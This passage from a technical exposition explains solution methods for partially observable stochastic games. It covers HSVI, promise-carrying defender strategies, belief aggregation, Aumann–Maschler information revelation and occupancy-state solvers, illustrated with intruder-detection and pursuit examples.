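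From the first round on, each round multiplies the error at belief 1/2 by 0.45, while the contraction argument gives only an upper bound of 0.9 on this factor. The error shrinks faster than the bound because half of all inspections at this belief end the game, so the continuation matters only half the time. Six rounds bring the value within 0.01 of the limit, whereas the general bound would require 44 rounds to guarantee that accuracy.

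### The linear program

A computer cannot apply H to infinitely many beliefs one at a time, but it can work with alpha-vectors. Suppose the current guess V is the upper edge of a finite list of vectors α₁, …, α_k. Horák and colleagues show that the following linear program solves the stage game at belief b:

maximise Σ b(s) x(s)

subject to x(s) ≤ Σ π₁(a₁) r(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ p(s′, o | s, a₁, a₂) β(a₁, o, s′) for every state s and every attacker action a₂.

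The first sum in the constraint runs over the defender's actions, and the second over its actions, its observations and the next states. Each attacker action has its own constraint, so x(s) cannot exceed what the defender gets when the attacker picks the action that is worst for the defender in state s. The numbers β(a₁, o, s′) represent what the defender does after taking a₁ and observing o. They are a weighted sum of the vectors on the list, with non-negative weights that are variables of the program. These weights add up to π₁(a₁) rather than 1, which keeps the program linear by avoiding products of two unknowns. The solution x is a new alpha-vector.

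The weights let the defender randomise among continuations, and the second round of value iteration shows why it needs to. After the first round, the list contains (1, 0) for inspecting L and (0, 1) for inspecting R. A defender who has just missed on L has one inspection left. If it chooses either vector with certainty, the intruder can go to the other server and the defender gets 0. An equal mix of the two guarantees the defender 0.5 wherever the intruder goes. Discounting this by one step gives the 0.45 in the table.

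The belief b appears only in the quantity to maximise, not in the constraints. The possible solutions are therefore the same finite set of corner points for every belief, and HV is again the upper edge of a finite list of vectors. Exact value iteration can thus continue for any number of rounds, but the list may become very long. In a POMDP, according to Horák and colleagues, each round raises the number of vectors to the power of the number of observations and multiplies the result by the number of actions. With two actions and two observations, one vector becomes 2, then 8, then 128, then 32,768. Many of these vectors are redundant, but people generally consider exact methods suitable only for very small POMDPs, and one-sided games are harder.

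### A strategy that is optimal at every step and still fails

Knowing V* is not quite enough to play well. In the two-server game, a defender who repeatedly solves the stage game at the current belief, draws an action from π₁ and updates the belief can end up inspecting L forever, although this procedure works in a POMDP.

At belief 1/2, inspecting L and inspecting R are both worth 0.909, so inspecting L with certainty is optimal for that step. If the defender inspects L and misses, the intruder was on R. In equilibrium the intruder then tosses a coin to choose its next location, so the defender's belief returns to 1/2 and inspecting L is optimal again. Although each choice is optimal at its step, a defender who always inspects L never catches an intruder who starts on R and stays there, so the strategy guarantees only 0.5 instead of 0.909.

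The error is in the term V(b′). If the intruder stays on R, the correct next belief is 0, meaning that it is certainly on R, and V(0) = 1. Staying on R is therefore a mistake in the stage game, as it would be if the defender knew about it and inspected R. But the defender does not see π₂. It updates its belief using the equilibrium strategy it has assumed, so its belief stays at 1/2 and it inspects L. Horák and colleagues make the same point with Matching Pennies, where the second player cannot see the first player's coin, expects 0 from either choice, and may always choose tails. The defender in a one-sided game therefore needs to remember more than its belief, which is all an agent needs to remember in a POMDP.

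Their remedy is to carry an alpha-vector forward along with the belief. This vector, ρ, is a promise: from now on, the defender's strategy must guarantee at least ρ(s) in every state s. At the start, ρ is the vector on the list with the highest value at the initial belief. The defender then repeats four steps:

1. Among all combinations of action probabilities π₁ and continuation vectors that keep the promise in every state, choose the one with the highest value at the current belief.
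2. Draw an action a₁ from π₁, take it and observe o.
3. Update the belief, using the attacker strategy that solves the stage game.
4. Make the continuation vector chosen for a₁ and o the new promise.

In the two-server game with an even start, the first promise might be (1, 0.818), the vector for inspecting L and then tossing coins. The defender can guarantee 1 against an intruder on L only by inspecting L at once. To guarantee 0.818 against an intruder on R, the defender needs a continuation worth at least 0.909 wherever the intruder goes next, because the continuation's payoff arrives one step later. The new promise is therefore (0.909, 0.909).

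Now suppose the defender inspects L with probability p. After a miss, no continuation can guarantee more than 0.909 against both possible locations, which is worth 0.818 today. The defender needs

p + 0.818(1 − p) ≥ 0.909 and (1 − p) + 0.818p ≥ 0.909.

The first inequality requires p to be at least 1/2 and the second requires it to be at most 1/2, so the defender has to toss a fair coin. The same promise then applies at every later step. The defender needs a coin for every inspection after the first because the intruder chose where to go. Chance placed the intruder before the first inspection, so that one needed no coin.

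The promise must hold in every state, so it does not depend on the defender's belief being right. If the real attacker does not follow the assumed strategy, the belief will be wrong and the defender may pick a poorer option among those that keep the promise, but it still gets what the first promise guaranteed. The method requires a list of vectors in which each vector can be achieved by some π₁ and some continuations mixed from the same list.

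The attacker has an easier task than the defender. It can calculate the defender's belief correctly, so it only has to play the stage game at that belief and doesn't have to keep a promise from earlier stages.

### Heuristic search value iteration

A practical solver has to avoid computing V* at beliefs that do not matter. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) presented the first general algorithm proven to approximate optimal strategies in these games. It adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons developed for POMDPs. The longer article by Horák and colleagues added the method for playing safely and a faster implementation.

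HSVI keeps two functions, one below V* and one above it, and narrows the gap between them until it is at most ε at the initial belief. At each belief, the lower bound is the largest value given by any alpha-vector in a list. The list starts with only the vector for the strategy that chooses every action with equal probability. The upper bound comes from a list of points, each of which pairs a belief with a number that V* cannot exceed there. Since V* is convex, it lies on or below any straight line between two such points. The first points come from an easier game in which the defender sees everything.

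In the two-server game, random inspection happens to be optimal, so the lower bound at belief 1/2 starts at the correct value, 0.909. A defender who could see the intruder would catch it immediately, so the upper bound starts at 1 for every belief. Solving the stage game at belief 1/2 with the upper bound in place of V gives 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, and HSVI adds the point (1/2, 0.95) to the list. A second update at the same belief gives 0.928, and a third gives 0.917, which is less than 0.01 above the lower bound.

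Larger games have many more beliefs, and the algorithm decides where to update by simulating play from the initial belief. At the belief b_t reached after t steps, it does the following.

1. Solve the stage game twice, once with the lower bound as V and once with the upper bound.
2. Add the alpha-vector from the first solution to the lower bound, and the value of the second, as a new point at b_t, to the upper bound.
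3. For each action and observation of the defender, work out the next belief and its *excess gap*, which is the distance between the bounds there minus the error allowed at step t + 1. Multiply this by the probability of that action and observation.
4. If the largest product is positive, move to that belief and start again from step 1. If not, return to the initial belief, updating the bounds once more at each earlier belief on the way.

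In step 3, the attacker's strategy comes from the lower-bound game and the defender's from the upper-bound game, so each side plays as if the bound more favourable to it were true. If this optimism is justified, the search has reached a belief that matters. Otherwise, the update at that belief corrects the optimism.

The allowed error is ε at the initial belief and grows with depth, because discounting reduces the effect of later errors on the initial value. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it is almost 0.03 after ten steps. In a game whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it exceeds 1 after about 44 steps. At that depth even the crudest bounds are accurate enough, so every simulation ends.

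The attacker causes a difficulty that POMDPs do not have. Once the bounds are close enough at a belief, the POMDP version can leave that belief alone. In a game, the attacker can alter its strategy slightly and steer play to a new belief right next to the old one, and then to another, without end. Horák and colleagues therefore tighten the allowed error a little at every step:

error(t + 1) = (error(t) − 2δD) / γ

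Here D is a small distance between beliefs, and δ limits how fast V* can change from one belief to another. Because of the extra margin, an update that settles one belief also settles every belief within distance D of it. Only finitely many beliefs can all be more than D apart from each other, so the algorithm must stop.

When the algorithm stops, the bounds differ by at most ε at the initial belief. The defender can play from the lower bound by carrying a promise forward, and the attacker can play from the upper bound. Neither can gain more than ε by deviating, so the two strategies form an ε-equilibrium. The defender's exploitability is also at most ε, rather than the 2ε that holds for ε-equilibria in general, because its strategy guarantees at least the lower bound. A user can also stop the algorithm early. Each vector's guarantee relies only on vectors already found, so the defender can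 always achieve the current lower bound.

### How large a game can HSVI solve?

Horák and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of security game. They scaled each game so that payoffs span 100 points, and counted it as solved when the bounds were within 1 point of each other. In the search games, an attacker tries to cross two guarded zones unseen. In the pursuit games, two pursuers hunt an evader on a grid three cells high. In the patrolling games, a patroller moves around a random graph and has a few steps to reach any attacked vertex, without being told that an attack has begun.

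| Game | 2017 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Search, three defenders (4,656 states, 121,239 transitions) | 27 minutes | 560 seconds |
| Search, two defenders (964 states, 9,633 transitions) | 3.5 hours | 640 seconds |
| Largest pursuit grid solved | 3 × 6, in 3.5 hours | 3 × 7, in 2.9 hours |
| Hardest patrolling setting, share solved in 10 hours | 60% with 13 vertices | 70% with 17 vertices |

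The number of states is a poor guide to how long a game takes to solve. The search game with two defenders has about a fifth as many states as the one with three, but took longer to solve with both versions. With only one defender in each zone, the two have to coordinate more carefully. The number of states is also a poor guide in the patrolling game. The later version solved even the 17-vertex instances in about five minutes when the defender had three steps to respond to an attack, but left 30 per cent of them unsolved after ten hours when the defender had four.

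These failures are mild, however. On the unsolved patrolling instances, the bounds were on average 3.8 points apart after ten hours, and on the 3 × 8 pursuit grid they were 1.2 points apart, just short of the target. Since the lower bound is guaranteed whenever the computation stops, a defender in the patrolling game would still have a strategy within about 4 points of optimal on average. The more serious limit is how fast the running time grows with the size of the game. The pursuit game took 4.5 seconds on a 3 × 3 grid and more than two thousand times as long on a 3 × 7 grid.

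Typically about 85 per cent of the computing time went into solving the linear programs and removing vectors and points that no longer affect the bounds. When the researchers improved the starting bounds by solving the simpler starting games more precisely, the pursuit games were solved about ten times faster. They suggest that starting bounds designed for a particular kind of game could bring further gains.

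*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends HSVI to games in which the attacker's available actions depend on the true state. The algorithm restricts each stage game to the permitted actions and still ends with an ε-equilibrium, though its worst-case bound becomes conservative as γ approaches 1. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) uses one-sided games to study a single agent that is unsure which of several models of the world is correct, and evaluates each policy by its worst case across those models.

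### Fewer beliefs instead of better bounds

Real networks quickly become too large for these methods. If an attacker may control any subset of 20 machines, there are 2²⁰ states, more than a million, and a belief must assign a probability to each. Horák replaced the full belief with a compact summary, which made much larger networks manageable, but the algorithm no longer guarantees a near-optimal solution.

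Hammar and Alpcan keep a form of guarantee by simplifying the set of beliefs. They choose a finite number of *representative beliefs* and assign every other belief to one or more of them, for instance to the nearest. When play would lead to a belief outside this finite set, they replace that belief with a representative. The result is an ordinary stochastic game whose visible states are the representative beliefs, and Shapley's iteration solves it. The value at any other belief is the value at its representative, or a weighted average if it has several.

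Suppose each belief has a single representative, and let ε now be the largest difference in V* between beliefs that share a representative. Hammar and Alpcan prove that the approximation differs from V* by at most ε/(1 − γ) at any belief. As the grid of representative beliefs becomes finer, ε shrinks and the approximation converges to V*.

In the two-server game, let the representative beliefs be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The intruder wants to bring the belief to 1/2, but the closest it can get is 1/3 or 2/3. The value x at either satisfies x = 2/3 + 0.9x/3, which gives x ≈ 0.952. The approximate value for an even start is therefore 0.952, while the true value is 0.909. The error of 0.043 is well within the proven bound of 0.61. Hammar and Alpcan used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, which makes the bound a hundred times ε. They also found that the bound was not tight, though it was closer to the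 actual error on finer grids.

The example also shows that the approximation can lie above V*. No defender strategy achieves 0.952, whereas the lower bound in HSVI comes with a strategy that achieves it. Good approximate values also do not automatically give a safe strategy. In this aggregate game, the best action is to inspect R at belief 1/3 and L at belief 2/3, with no randomising. A defender who follows these choices has a deterministic schedule, which guarantees at most 1/2 from an even start. Hammar and Alpcan refer to the analysis by Horák and colleagues for turning their values into an ε-equilibrium, but that analysis relies on a list of alpha-vectors that support one another, and a table of values at representative beliefs does not contain such a list.

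The method's advantage is speed. Hammar and Alpcan measured how long it and HSVI each took to reduce the error to 10 on small versions of the intrusion-response game, a pursuit game and a patrolling game.

| Game | Belief aggregation | HSVI |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion response | 6.9 s | 10.6 s |
| Pursuit | 35.3 s | 153.9 s |
| Patrolling | 55.8 s | 321.9 s |
| Average | 32.6 s | 162.1 s |

On average, belief aggregation needed 79 per cent less time to reach an error of 10, but only about a third less on the intrusion-response game. An error of 10 is a loose target. In the smallest intrusion-response game, V* lies between about −24 and −16 at every belief, so a constant guess of −20 would meet it. Given more time, HSVI reached slightly lower errors than belief aggregation, and Hammar and Alpcan recommend HSVI when accuracy matters more than speed.

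Hammar and Alpcan's largest test was an intrusion-response game with 500 components and 10,000 possible observations, which is too large for HSVI to solve. A regular grid of beliefs would also have been too large, since even dividing probability into tenths gives about 3 × 10²⁰ points over 501 states. They instead picked 100 representative beliefs by hand, all of which give zero probability to more than one component being compromised, because most of the uncertainty in this game is about whether an intrusion has begun. They used their knowledge of this game to choose the beliefs, and another network might need different ones.

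Nobody knows V* for a game of this size, so the researchers could not measure the error. They instead used approximate exploitability, which replaces exact best responses with opponents trained by reinforcement learning. By this measure, belief aggregation found good strategies faster than neural fictitious self-play, a learning method without guarantees. But a trained opponent may miss the best attack, in which case the true exploitability is higher than measured.

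## How much should the better-informed player reveal?

In the two-server game, the intruder can conceal its position without lowering its payoff, because both servers are worth the same to it. But an informed player usually has to act on its information to profit from it, and an opponent who sees the action learns something from it.

Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked out the basic theory of this trade-off between 1965 and 1968, while studying arms control negotiations. Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995) collects their papers. In their model, chance draws a state once, with probabilities that both players know, and only the informed player learns the result. The two players then play the same matrix game repeatedly, with payoffs that depend on the state. After each round, both see the actions chosen, but the uninformed player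 does not see the payoff. The informed player tries to maximise the long-run average payoff per round, without discounting, and the uninformed player tries to minimise it.

The secret file from the discussion of worst-case assumptions gives an example. The file is equally likely to be on server A or server B, and only the attacker knows which. Each day, the attacker raids one server and the defender guards one. Going offline is no longer an option. The attacker gains 1 by raiding the right server while it is unguarded, and 0 otherwise. The file's contents change daily, so it is always worth stealing again.

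On a single day, as before, raiding the right server gives the attacker an expected gain of 1/2. If it does so every day, the defender learns from the first raid where the file is and guards that server from then on, so the attacker gains nothing more. An attacker who ignores the information and picks a server by coin toss each day has an expected gain of 1/4 a day. If the game lasts two days, the best plan is to pick by coin toss on the first day and raid the right server on the second, for an expected average of 3/8 a day.

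### The value of unused information

Let p be the uninformed player's probability that the state is a. If neither player could use any information about the state, they would face an average matrix, in which each entry is p times the payoff in state a plus 1 − p times the payoff in state b. Let u(p) be the value of this matrix. In the file game, where state a means that the file is on server A, u(p) = p(1 − p).

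Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the real game is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph, cav u looks like a string stretched tightly over the curve of u. Renault's survey, also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018), illustrates the theorem with three two-state games, one of which has the same payoffs as the file game.

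In the file game, u is concave, so cav u equals u. In the long run, the attacker can do no better than to ignore what it knows, which gets it 1/4 at an even prior.

Another of the games has the opposite solution. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom and the opponent chooses Left or Right. The informed player loses 1 if the choices are Bottom and Right in state a, or Top and Left in state b, and every other payoff is 0. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is negative unless the opponent is certain of the state, and cav u is 0 everywhere. The informed player should always play Top in state a and Bottom in state b. This reveals the state at once, but the opponent cannot exploit it because those rows contain only zeros. If the informed player ignored the information, they would lose 1/4 per round on average at an even prior.

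### Revealing part of the information

In the remaining game, neither revealing everything nor revealing nothing works. Each entry lists the informed player's payoff in state a, then its payoff in state b.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |

If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent chooses Middle in state a and Left in state b, and the payoff is 0. If it reveals nothing, the opponent's belief stays at 1/2 and the opponent chooses Right, where 2 and −2 average to 0, so u(1/2) = 0. But u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|, which peaks at 1 when p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. The concave envelope cav u is flat between these peaks, so cav u(1/2) = 1.

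To get this payoff, the informed player has to move the opponent's belief to one of the peaks. It does so with a lottery that depends on the state:

- In state a, it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4.
- In state b, it picks Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4.

It then plays the row it has picked in every round. An opponent who sees Top and knows the lottery believes that the state is a with probability

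(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

At this belief, Left gives the informed player an expected payoff of 3, Middle gives 1, and Right gives 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1, so the opponent cannot push the expected payoff below 1. The same holds for Bottom, with the states reversed.

The probabilities come from a general rule, the *splitting lemma*. The informed player can bring about any set of beliefs whose average is the current belief. If it wants the opponent to hold belief p_s with probability λ_s, it should send signal s in state k with probability

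λ_s × p_s(k) / p(k)

For the signal Top in state a, this is (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4. If the prior probability of state a were 0.6, the belief would have to reach 3/4 with probability 0.7 and 1/4 with probability 0.3. The informed player would then pick Top with probability 0.875 in state a and about 0.44 in state b.

### Why no strategy earns more

Splitting shows that the informed player can guarantee cav u. It cannot do better in the long run. The opponent's expected belief after each round equals its belief before that round, so the expected squared changes in p, summed over the whole game, are at most p(1 − p) at the starting belief, which is at most 1/4. The belief therefore hardly moves in all but a few rounds. In those rounds of little movement, the informed player's action hardly depends on the state, so an opponent who plays optimally in the average matrix holds the payoff close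 to u at the current belief. Because the possible beliefs average to the prior, the long-run average payoff is at most cav u.

Renault's version of the proof also covers games of finite length. With two equally likely states, the average payoff over T rounds exceeds cav u by at most M/√T, where M is the size of the largest payoff. In the file game, the attacker's knowledge is therefore worth at most an extra 0.1 a day over 100 days and 0.01 a day over 10,000 days.

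The first half of the theorem does not depend on averaging payoffs. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) replaces the average with a broad class of payoffs that no finite number of rounds can affect, and proves that the most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u. The result leaves open whether the uninformed player has a single strategy that limits the informed player to cav u.

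The value here is concave in the belief, whereas the defender's value function in a one-sided POSG is convex. The difference arises because the uninformed player minimises here but maximises in a one-sided POSG. In both models, each of that player's strategies guarantees a payoff that is linear in the belief. The value is the lower envelope of these linear functions if the player minimises and the upper envelope if it maximises.

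### How the uninformed player protects itself

The uninformed player can compute its belief only if it knows the informed player's strategy. Blackwell's theory of *approachability* (1956) provides a defence that needs only the record of play.

For each state, the uninformed player keeps a running average of what the informed player would have earned per round if that were the true state. It can calculate this because it sees all the actions and knows all the matrices. It then tries to keep each average at or below a target. To find the targets, it draws the straight line that touches cav u at the prior. The target for each state is the line's height at the belief that gives that state probability 1. In the file game with an even prior, this line is flat, so both targets are 1/4.

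The defender in the file game then does the following each day:

- If neither average is above 1/4, it guards either server.
- If only the average for server A is above 1/4, it guards A, and likewise for B.
- If both are above 1/4, it guards A with a probability equal to A's share of the total excess, and otherwise guards B.

Suppose the file is on A and the attacker raids A every day. Whenever the average for A rises above 1/4, the defender guards A until the average falls back, so the attacker eventually averages at most about 1/4 a day. The defender never has to work out where the file is. By Blackwell's theorem, the expected distance between the averages and their targets after t days is at most 2/√t in this game, or 0.02 after 10,000 days. Kohlberg showed in 1975 that this kind of strategy is optimal for the uninformed player in the long run. The list of targets serves the same purpose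 as the alpha-vector that a defender carries forward as a promise in a one-sided POSG.

### Hiding an objective from a learner

The theorem describes optimal strategies, but as late as 2008, Gilpin and Sandholm noted that no one had yet studied algorithms for computing them. A later application comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers an expert's objective by watching the expert act. The usual methods assume that the expert is not trying to mislead the program. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In the paper, the expert is a network attacker and the learner is a defender. Both see the state of the network, which changes as they act, but only the attacker knows its intent.

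The defender's strategy again cannot rely on a belief. Zhang and colleagues derive it from a second game, the *dual game*, in which the attacker chooses its own intent and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender keeps a list of these bonuses, one for each intent, and updates it using only the attacker's last action and the new state of the network.

An example with a thief and a guard shows the benefit of learning during play. In each of two rounds, the thief visits a museum or a gallery. The thief values one place at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, and gets only half the value if the guard is there. Old records show a thief who preferred the gallery, but the current thief prefers the museum. A guard who relies on the records goes to the gallery both times and loses 2/3 each time, or 4/3 in total. A guard who tosses a coin in the first round loses 1/2 on average. After seeing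 the thief go to the museum, this guard goes there in the second round and loses 1/3, for a total of 5/6.

However, this thief reveals its preference too early. If the guard initially considers both preferences equally likely, the thief can choose a place by coin toss in the first round and go to its favourite in the second. This earns it 3/8 and then 1/2, or 7/8 in total. Learning still helps the guard a great deal, but the thief loses a little less by hiding its preference at first.

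Zhang and colleagues also simulated intrusions on random attack graphs, which are maps of how one successful exploit makes others possible. They used 20 graphs of each size from 6 to 10 nodes, with ten possible intents. On average, attackers earned less against the adaptive defence than against a defence based on an intent inferred from old data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker "can only deceive for so long" before it has to pursue its real goal. But the comparison favours their method because the old data usually pointed to the wrong intent. A fixed defence designed to cope with all ten intents would have been a harder test.

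The defender can also be the better-informed player. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), Pan, Guan and colleagues study a defender who knows which of several sites is the real asset. An attacker travels across a graph towards the sites and watches the defender send resources to one site at a time. Resources sent to a decoy may mislead the attacker but do not strengthen the real asset. The defender's strategy affects both its payoff and the attacker's belief about which site is real, so a direct formulation multiplies unknowns together. Pan and colleagues treat each product of a belief and an action probability as a single variable, which turns the problem into a linear program. The solution uses decoys only when they improve the defender's result.

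### When to reveal

In Aumann and Maschler's model, the informed player can do all its signalling in the first round, because every round is the same. In a *differential game*, where the players control motion in continuous time, the best moment to reveal information depends on where the players are and how much time is left. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) recounts Cardaliaguet's result that belief splitting is still optimal in differential games.

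Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, use this result to make such games much smaller. If there are I possible payoff functions, the informed player never needs to randomise among more than I actions at any point, even if it has infinitely many to choose from. The reason is that a belief over I possibilities can always be split optimally into at most I new beliefs. With two possibilities and ten time steps, the informed player's problem has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. (Their informed player minimises a cost, so the stretched string lies under the curve instead of over it.)

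The main example is an American football play with 22 players, in which only the offence knows whether it will run or throw. With just ten possible values for each component of the players' movements, a conventional game tree would have a size of about 10⁴⁴⁰. The method solved the game in 30 minutes on a laptop, and in the solution the offence concealed its choice for the first half second. In a simpler pursuit game with a known solution, a related version of the method hid the target for an average of 0.60 seconds, compared with the correct time of 0.5. The theory requires motion without randomness. If the motion is random, the informed player cannot control its opponent's belief exactly, and the calculation gives only a lower bound on the informed player's loss.

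*On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026) examines what determines when an evader should reveal its type. The evader is 1.5 times as effective along one axis as along the other, and the pursuer does not know which axis is stronger. To keep the secret, the evader has to move as if the other axis were the strong one, so it cannot fully use its strength. The game lasts 10 time units, and the advantage in control passes from the pursuer to the evader around time 5. In all four versions tried, the evader did best to hide at first and reveal its strong axis during the game. The more abrupt the change in advantage, the closer the best time to reveal was to 5. But Milzman and Maity allow only complete hiding followed by complete revelation, so their method could not find a partial lottery like the one with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. They also choose the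 time before the evader learns its own type, and leave open whether the evader would keep to the plan afterwards.

For a robot, the calculation also has to be fast enough to repeat during play. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) achieves this for games with linear motion and quadratic costs by separating signalling from control. An outer calculation adjusts how much each action reveals, and an inner one finds the best motion for that amount of signalling. This cut the time for the simpler pursuit game from five minutes to less than one minute.

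They then simulated a drone that conceals which of two landing zones it is heading for while an adversary's velocity varies at random. Recalculating the strategy at every step took 72 milliseconds on average. Over 1,600 runs, it lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.105 compared with following the original strategy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.088 to 0.123. The reduction varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The speed-up applies only to the informed player, because the adversary has to solve the dual game, which benefits less from the linear and quadratic structure.

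## What changes when both players are uncertain?

In a one-sided game, the attacker can work out the defender's belief, so a single belief about the state describes the situation. When both players have private information, each also has to consider what the other believes.

The three-server game gives an example. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to start on server A, B or C, and the defender inspects A with probability 1/2 and B or C with probability 1/4 each. The intruder stays where it is during the first step and does not learn which server the defender inspected. If the inspection misses, the possible combinations have these probabilities:

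| | Intruder on A | Intruder on B | Intruder on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender inspected A** | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Defender inspected B** | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Defender inspected C** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

A defender who inspected A thinks that the intruder is equally likely to be on B or C. An intruder on B thinks that the defender inspected A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. To predict where this intruder will go next, the defender has to work out what the intruder expects a defender who inspected C to do next, even though the defender knows that it inspected A. A defender who inspected C would also consider an intruder on A possible. These beliefs about beliefs are called *nested beliefs*. The chain can continue indefinitely, but every belief in it can be calculated from the nine numbers in the table.

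### Why a player's history is not enough

Dynamic programming splits a problem into smaller ones and solves each separately. In a POMDP, the agent's history defines such a subproblem because it determines the belief. Delage and colleagues use their two-step version of Matching Pennies to show why splitting the problem by history fails when there is an opponent.

Suppose the defender first chooses heads or tails in secret, and the attacker then chooses. The defender wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the defender chooses heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 when the attacker chooses heads and 1 − 2p when the attacker chooses tails. The attacker's history when it chooses is the same for every p, so that history alone does not determine the expected payoff of either choice.

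The players' joint history determines the payoffs, but it does not define a subproblem either. Solving the second step separately for each joint history would have the attacker choose tails after heads and heads after tails, so the defender would always lose 1. The attacker cannot play this way, because it cannot tell the two cases apart and must use the same probabilities in both. A subproblem therefore has to include every joint history that may have occurred, with its probability.

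### Occupancy states

An *occupancy state* is a probability distribution over the joint histories of both players. The table for the three-server game is one, restricted to the cases in which the intruder is still free. Write σ(h₁, h₂) for the probability that the defender has history h₁ and the attacker has history h₂. Suppose the defender now takes action a₁ with probability π₁(a₁ | h₁), the attacker takes a₂ with probability π₂(a₂ | h₂), and they observe o₁ and o₂. With the letters slightly changed, Delage and colleagues give the probability of the extended histories as

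σ′(h₁a₁o₁, h₂a₂o₂) = σ(h₁, h₂) π₁(a₁ | h₁) π₂(a₂ | h₂) Σ b(s | h₁, h₂) p(s′, o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the current state s and the next state s′. The belief b(s | h₁, h₂) is easy to compute, because someone who knows both histories knows both players' actions and does not have to assume anything about their strategies.

A *decision rule* lists a player's action probabilities for every history that the player may have at one step. Once both decision rules are fixed, the next occupancy state follows with certainty. Neither player observes it during play, since it depends on the other's strategy, but a planner can compute with it in advance. The value function then satisfies an equation of the same kind as Shapley's:

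V*(σ) = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of [ r(σ, π₁, π₂) + γ V*(σ′) ]

Here π₁ and π₂ are decision rules, and r is the expected reward at the current step. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, had already written the value as a function of such distributions. But their reduction assumed that the players' past decision rules were public, which is doubtful when opponents want to deceive each other. Delage and colleagues proved that the equation holds without this assumption.

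In Matching Pennies, the occupancy state at the second step is p. The attacker picks whichever side is worse for the defender, so the value at that step is the smaller of 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p. The defender maximizes this value by choosing p = 1/2, which makes the value of the game 0.

The drawback is that occupancy states and the set of decision rules grow very quickly with the number of steps. Competitive Tiger, one of the test games that Delage and colleagues use, has only two states, but each player has four actions and three possible observations, so the number of possible histories for each player multiplies by 12 at every step. By the fourth step, each player may have any of 1,728 histories, and an occupancy state has to cover about three million pairs of histories. The defender has 4¹⁷²⁸ deterministic decision rules for that step alone.

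### The shape of the value function

In the one-sided game, convexity made it possible to compute the value function from a finite list of vectors. Wiggers and colleagues found a similar structure for two uncertain players by splitting the occupancy state into two parts. The defender's *marginal* gives the probability of each defender history. The *conditional* gives the probability of each attacker history once the defender's history is known. In the three-server table, the defender's marginal is the list of row totals (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and the conditional gives the proportions within each row. Splitting the table by columns instead gives the attacker's marginal.

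Their theorem has two halves:

- If the proportions within each row stay fixed, the value is concave in the defender's marginal.
- If the proportions within each column stay fixed, the value is convex in the attacker's marginal.

The first half holds because the defender knows which row it is in, so for any fixed attacker strategy for the rest of the game, it can choose its best response for each row separately. The total expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs for each row, weighted by the row totals, which is linear in the marginal. The attacker picks the strategy with the lowest total, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is concave. The second half follows in the same way with the roles reversed.

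The second step of Matching Pennies, for example, has two rows, heads and tails, and only one column because the attacker knows nothing. The value rises from −1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/2 and falls back to −1 at p = 1, so it is concave in p. Aumann and Maschler's model also starts with a single column, while a one-sided POSG has a single row, so its value function is convex.

This shape is of limited use to a solver, because a bound computed at one occupancy state carries over to another only if the two have the same conditional. Delage and colleagues therefore added a rule that applies to any two occupancy states. If there is no discounting, h steps remain and the rewards span a range R, then the values of the two states differ by at most hR/2 times the distance between them, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Occupancy states with no joint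 history in common are at distance 2, so the rule allows their values to differ by hR, the full range of possible payoffs. The rule is thus useful only for occupancy states that are close together.

In *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023) also warn that such a distance rule can generalise poorly. For finite horizons, they prove the stronger property that the value function is convex in the whole occupancy state when written in suitable coordinates.

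### A solver for short games

With these bounds, Delage and colleagues built the first HSVI-style solver that provably reaches an ε-equilibrium in any finite-horizon zero-sum POSG. Like the one-sided version, it simulates play with each side acting optimistically, then tightens an upper and a lower bound as it works back through the simulated steps. The difference is that each choice in the simulation is now a complete decision rule.

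The solver keeps a list of strategies for each player. At a given occupancy state, a linear program finds the defender's decision rule with the best worst-case result against the strategies on the attacker's list. Its dual gives the attacker a probability distribution over those strategies. This distribution comes with a limit on what any defender can achieve against it, whereas a strategy built from locally optimal steps can be exploitable, as in the one-sided game.

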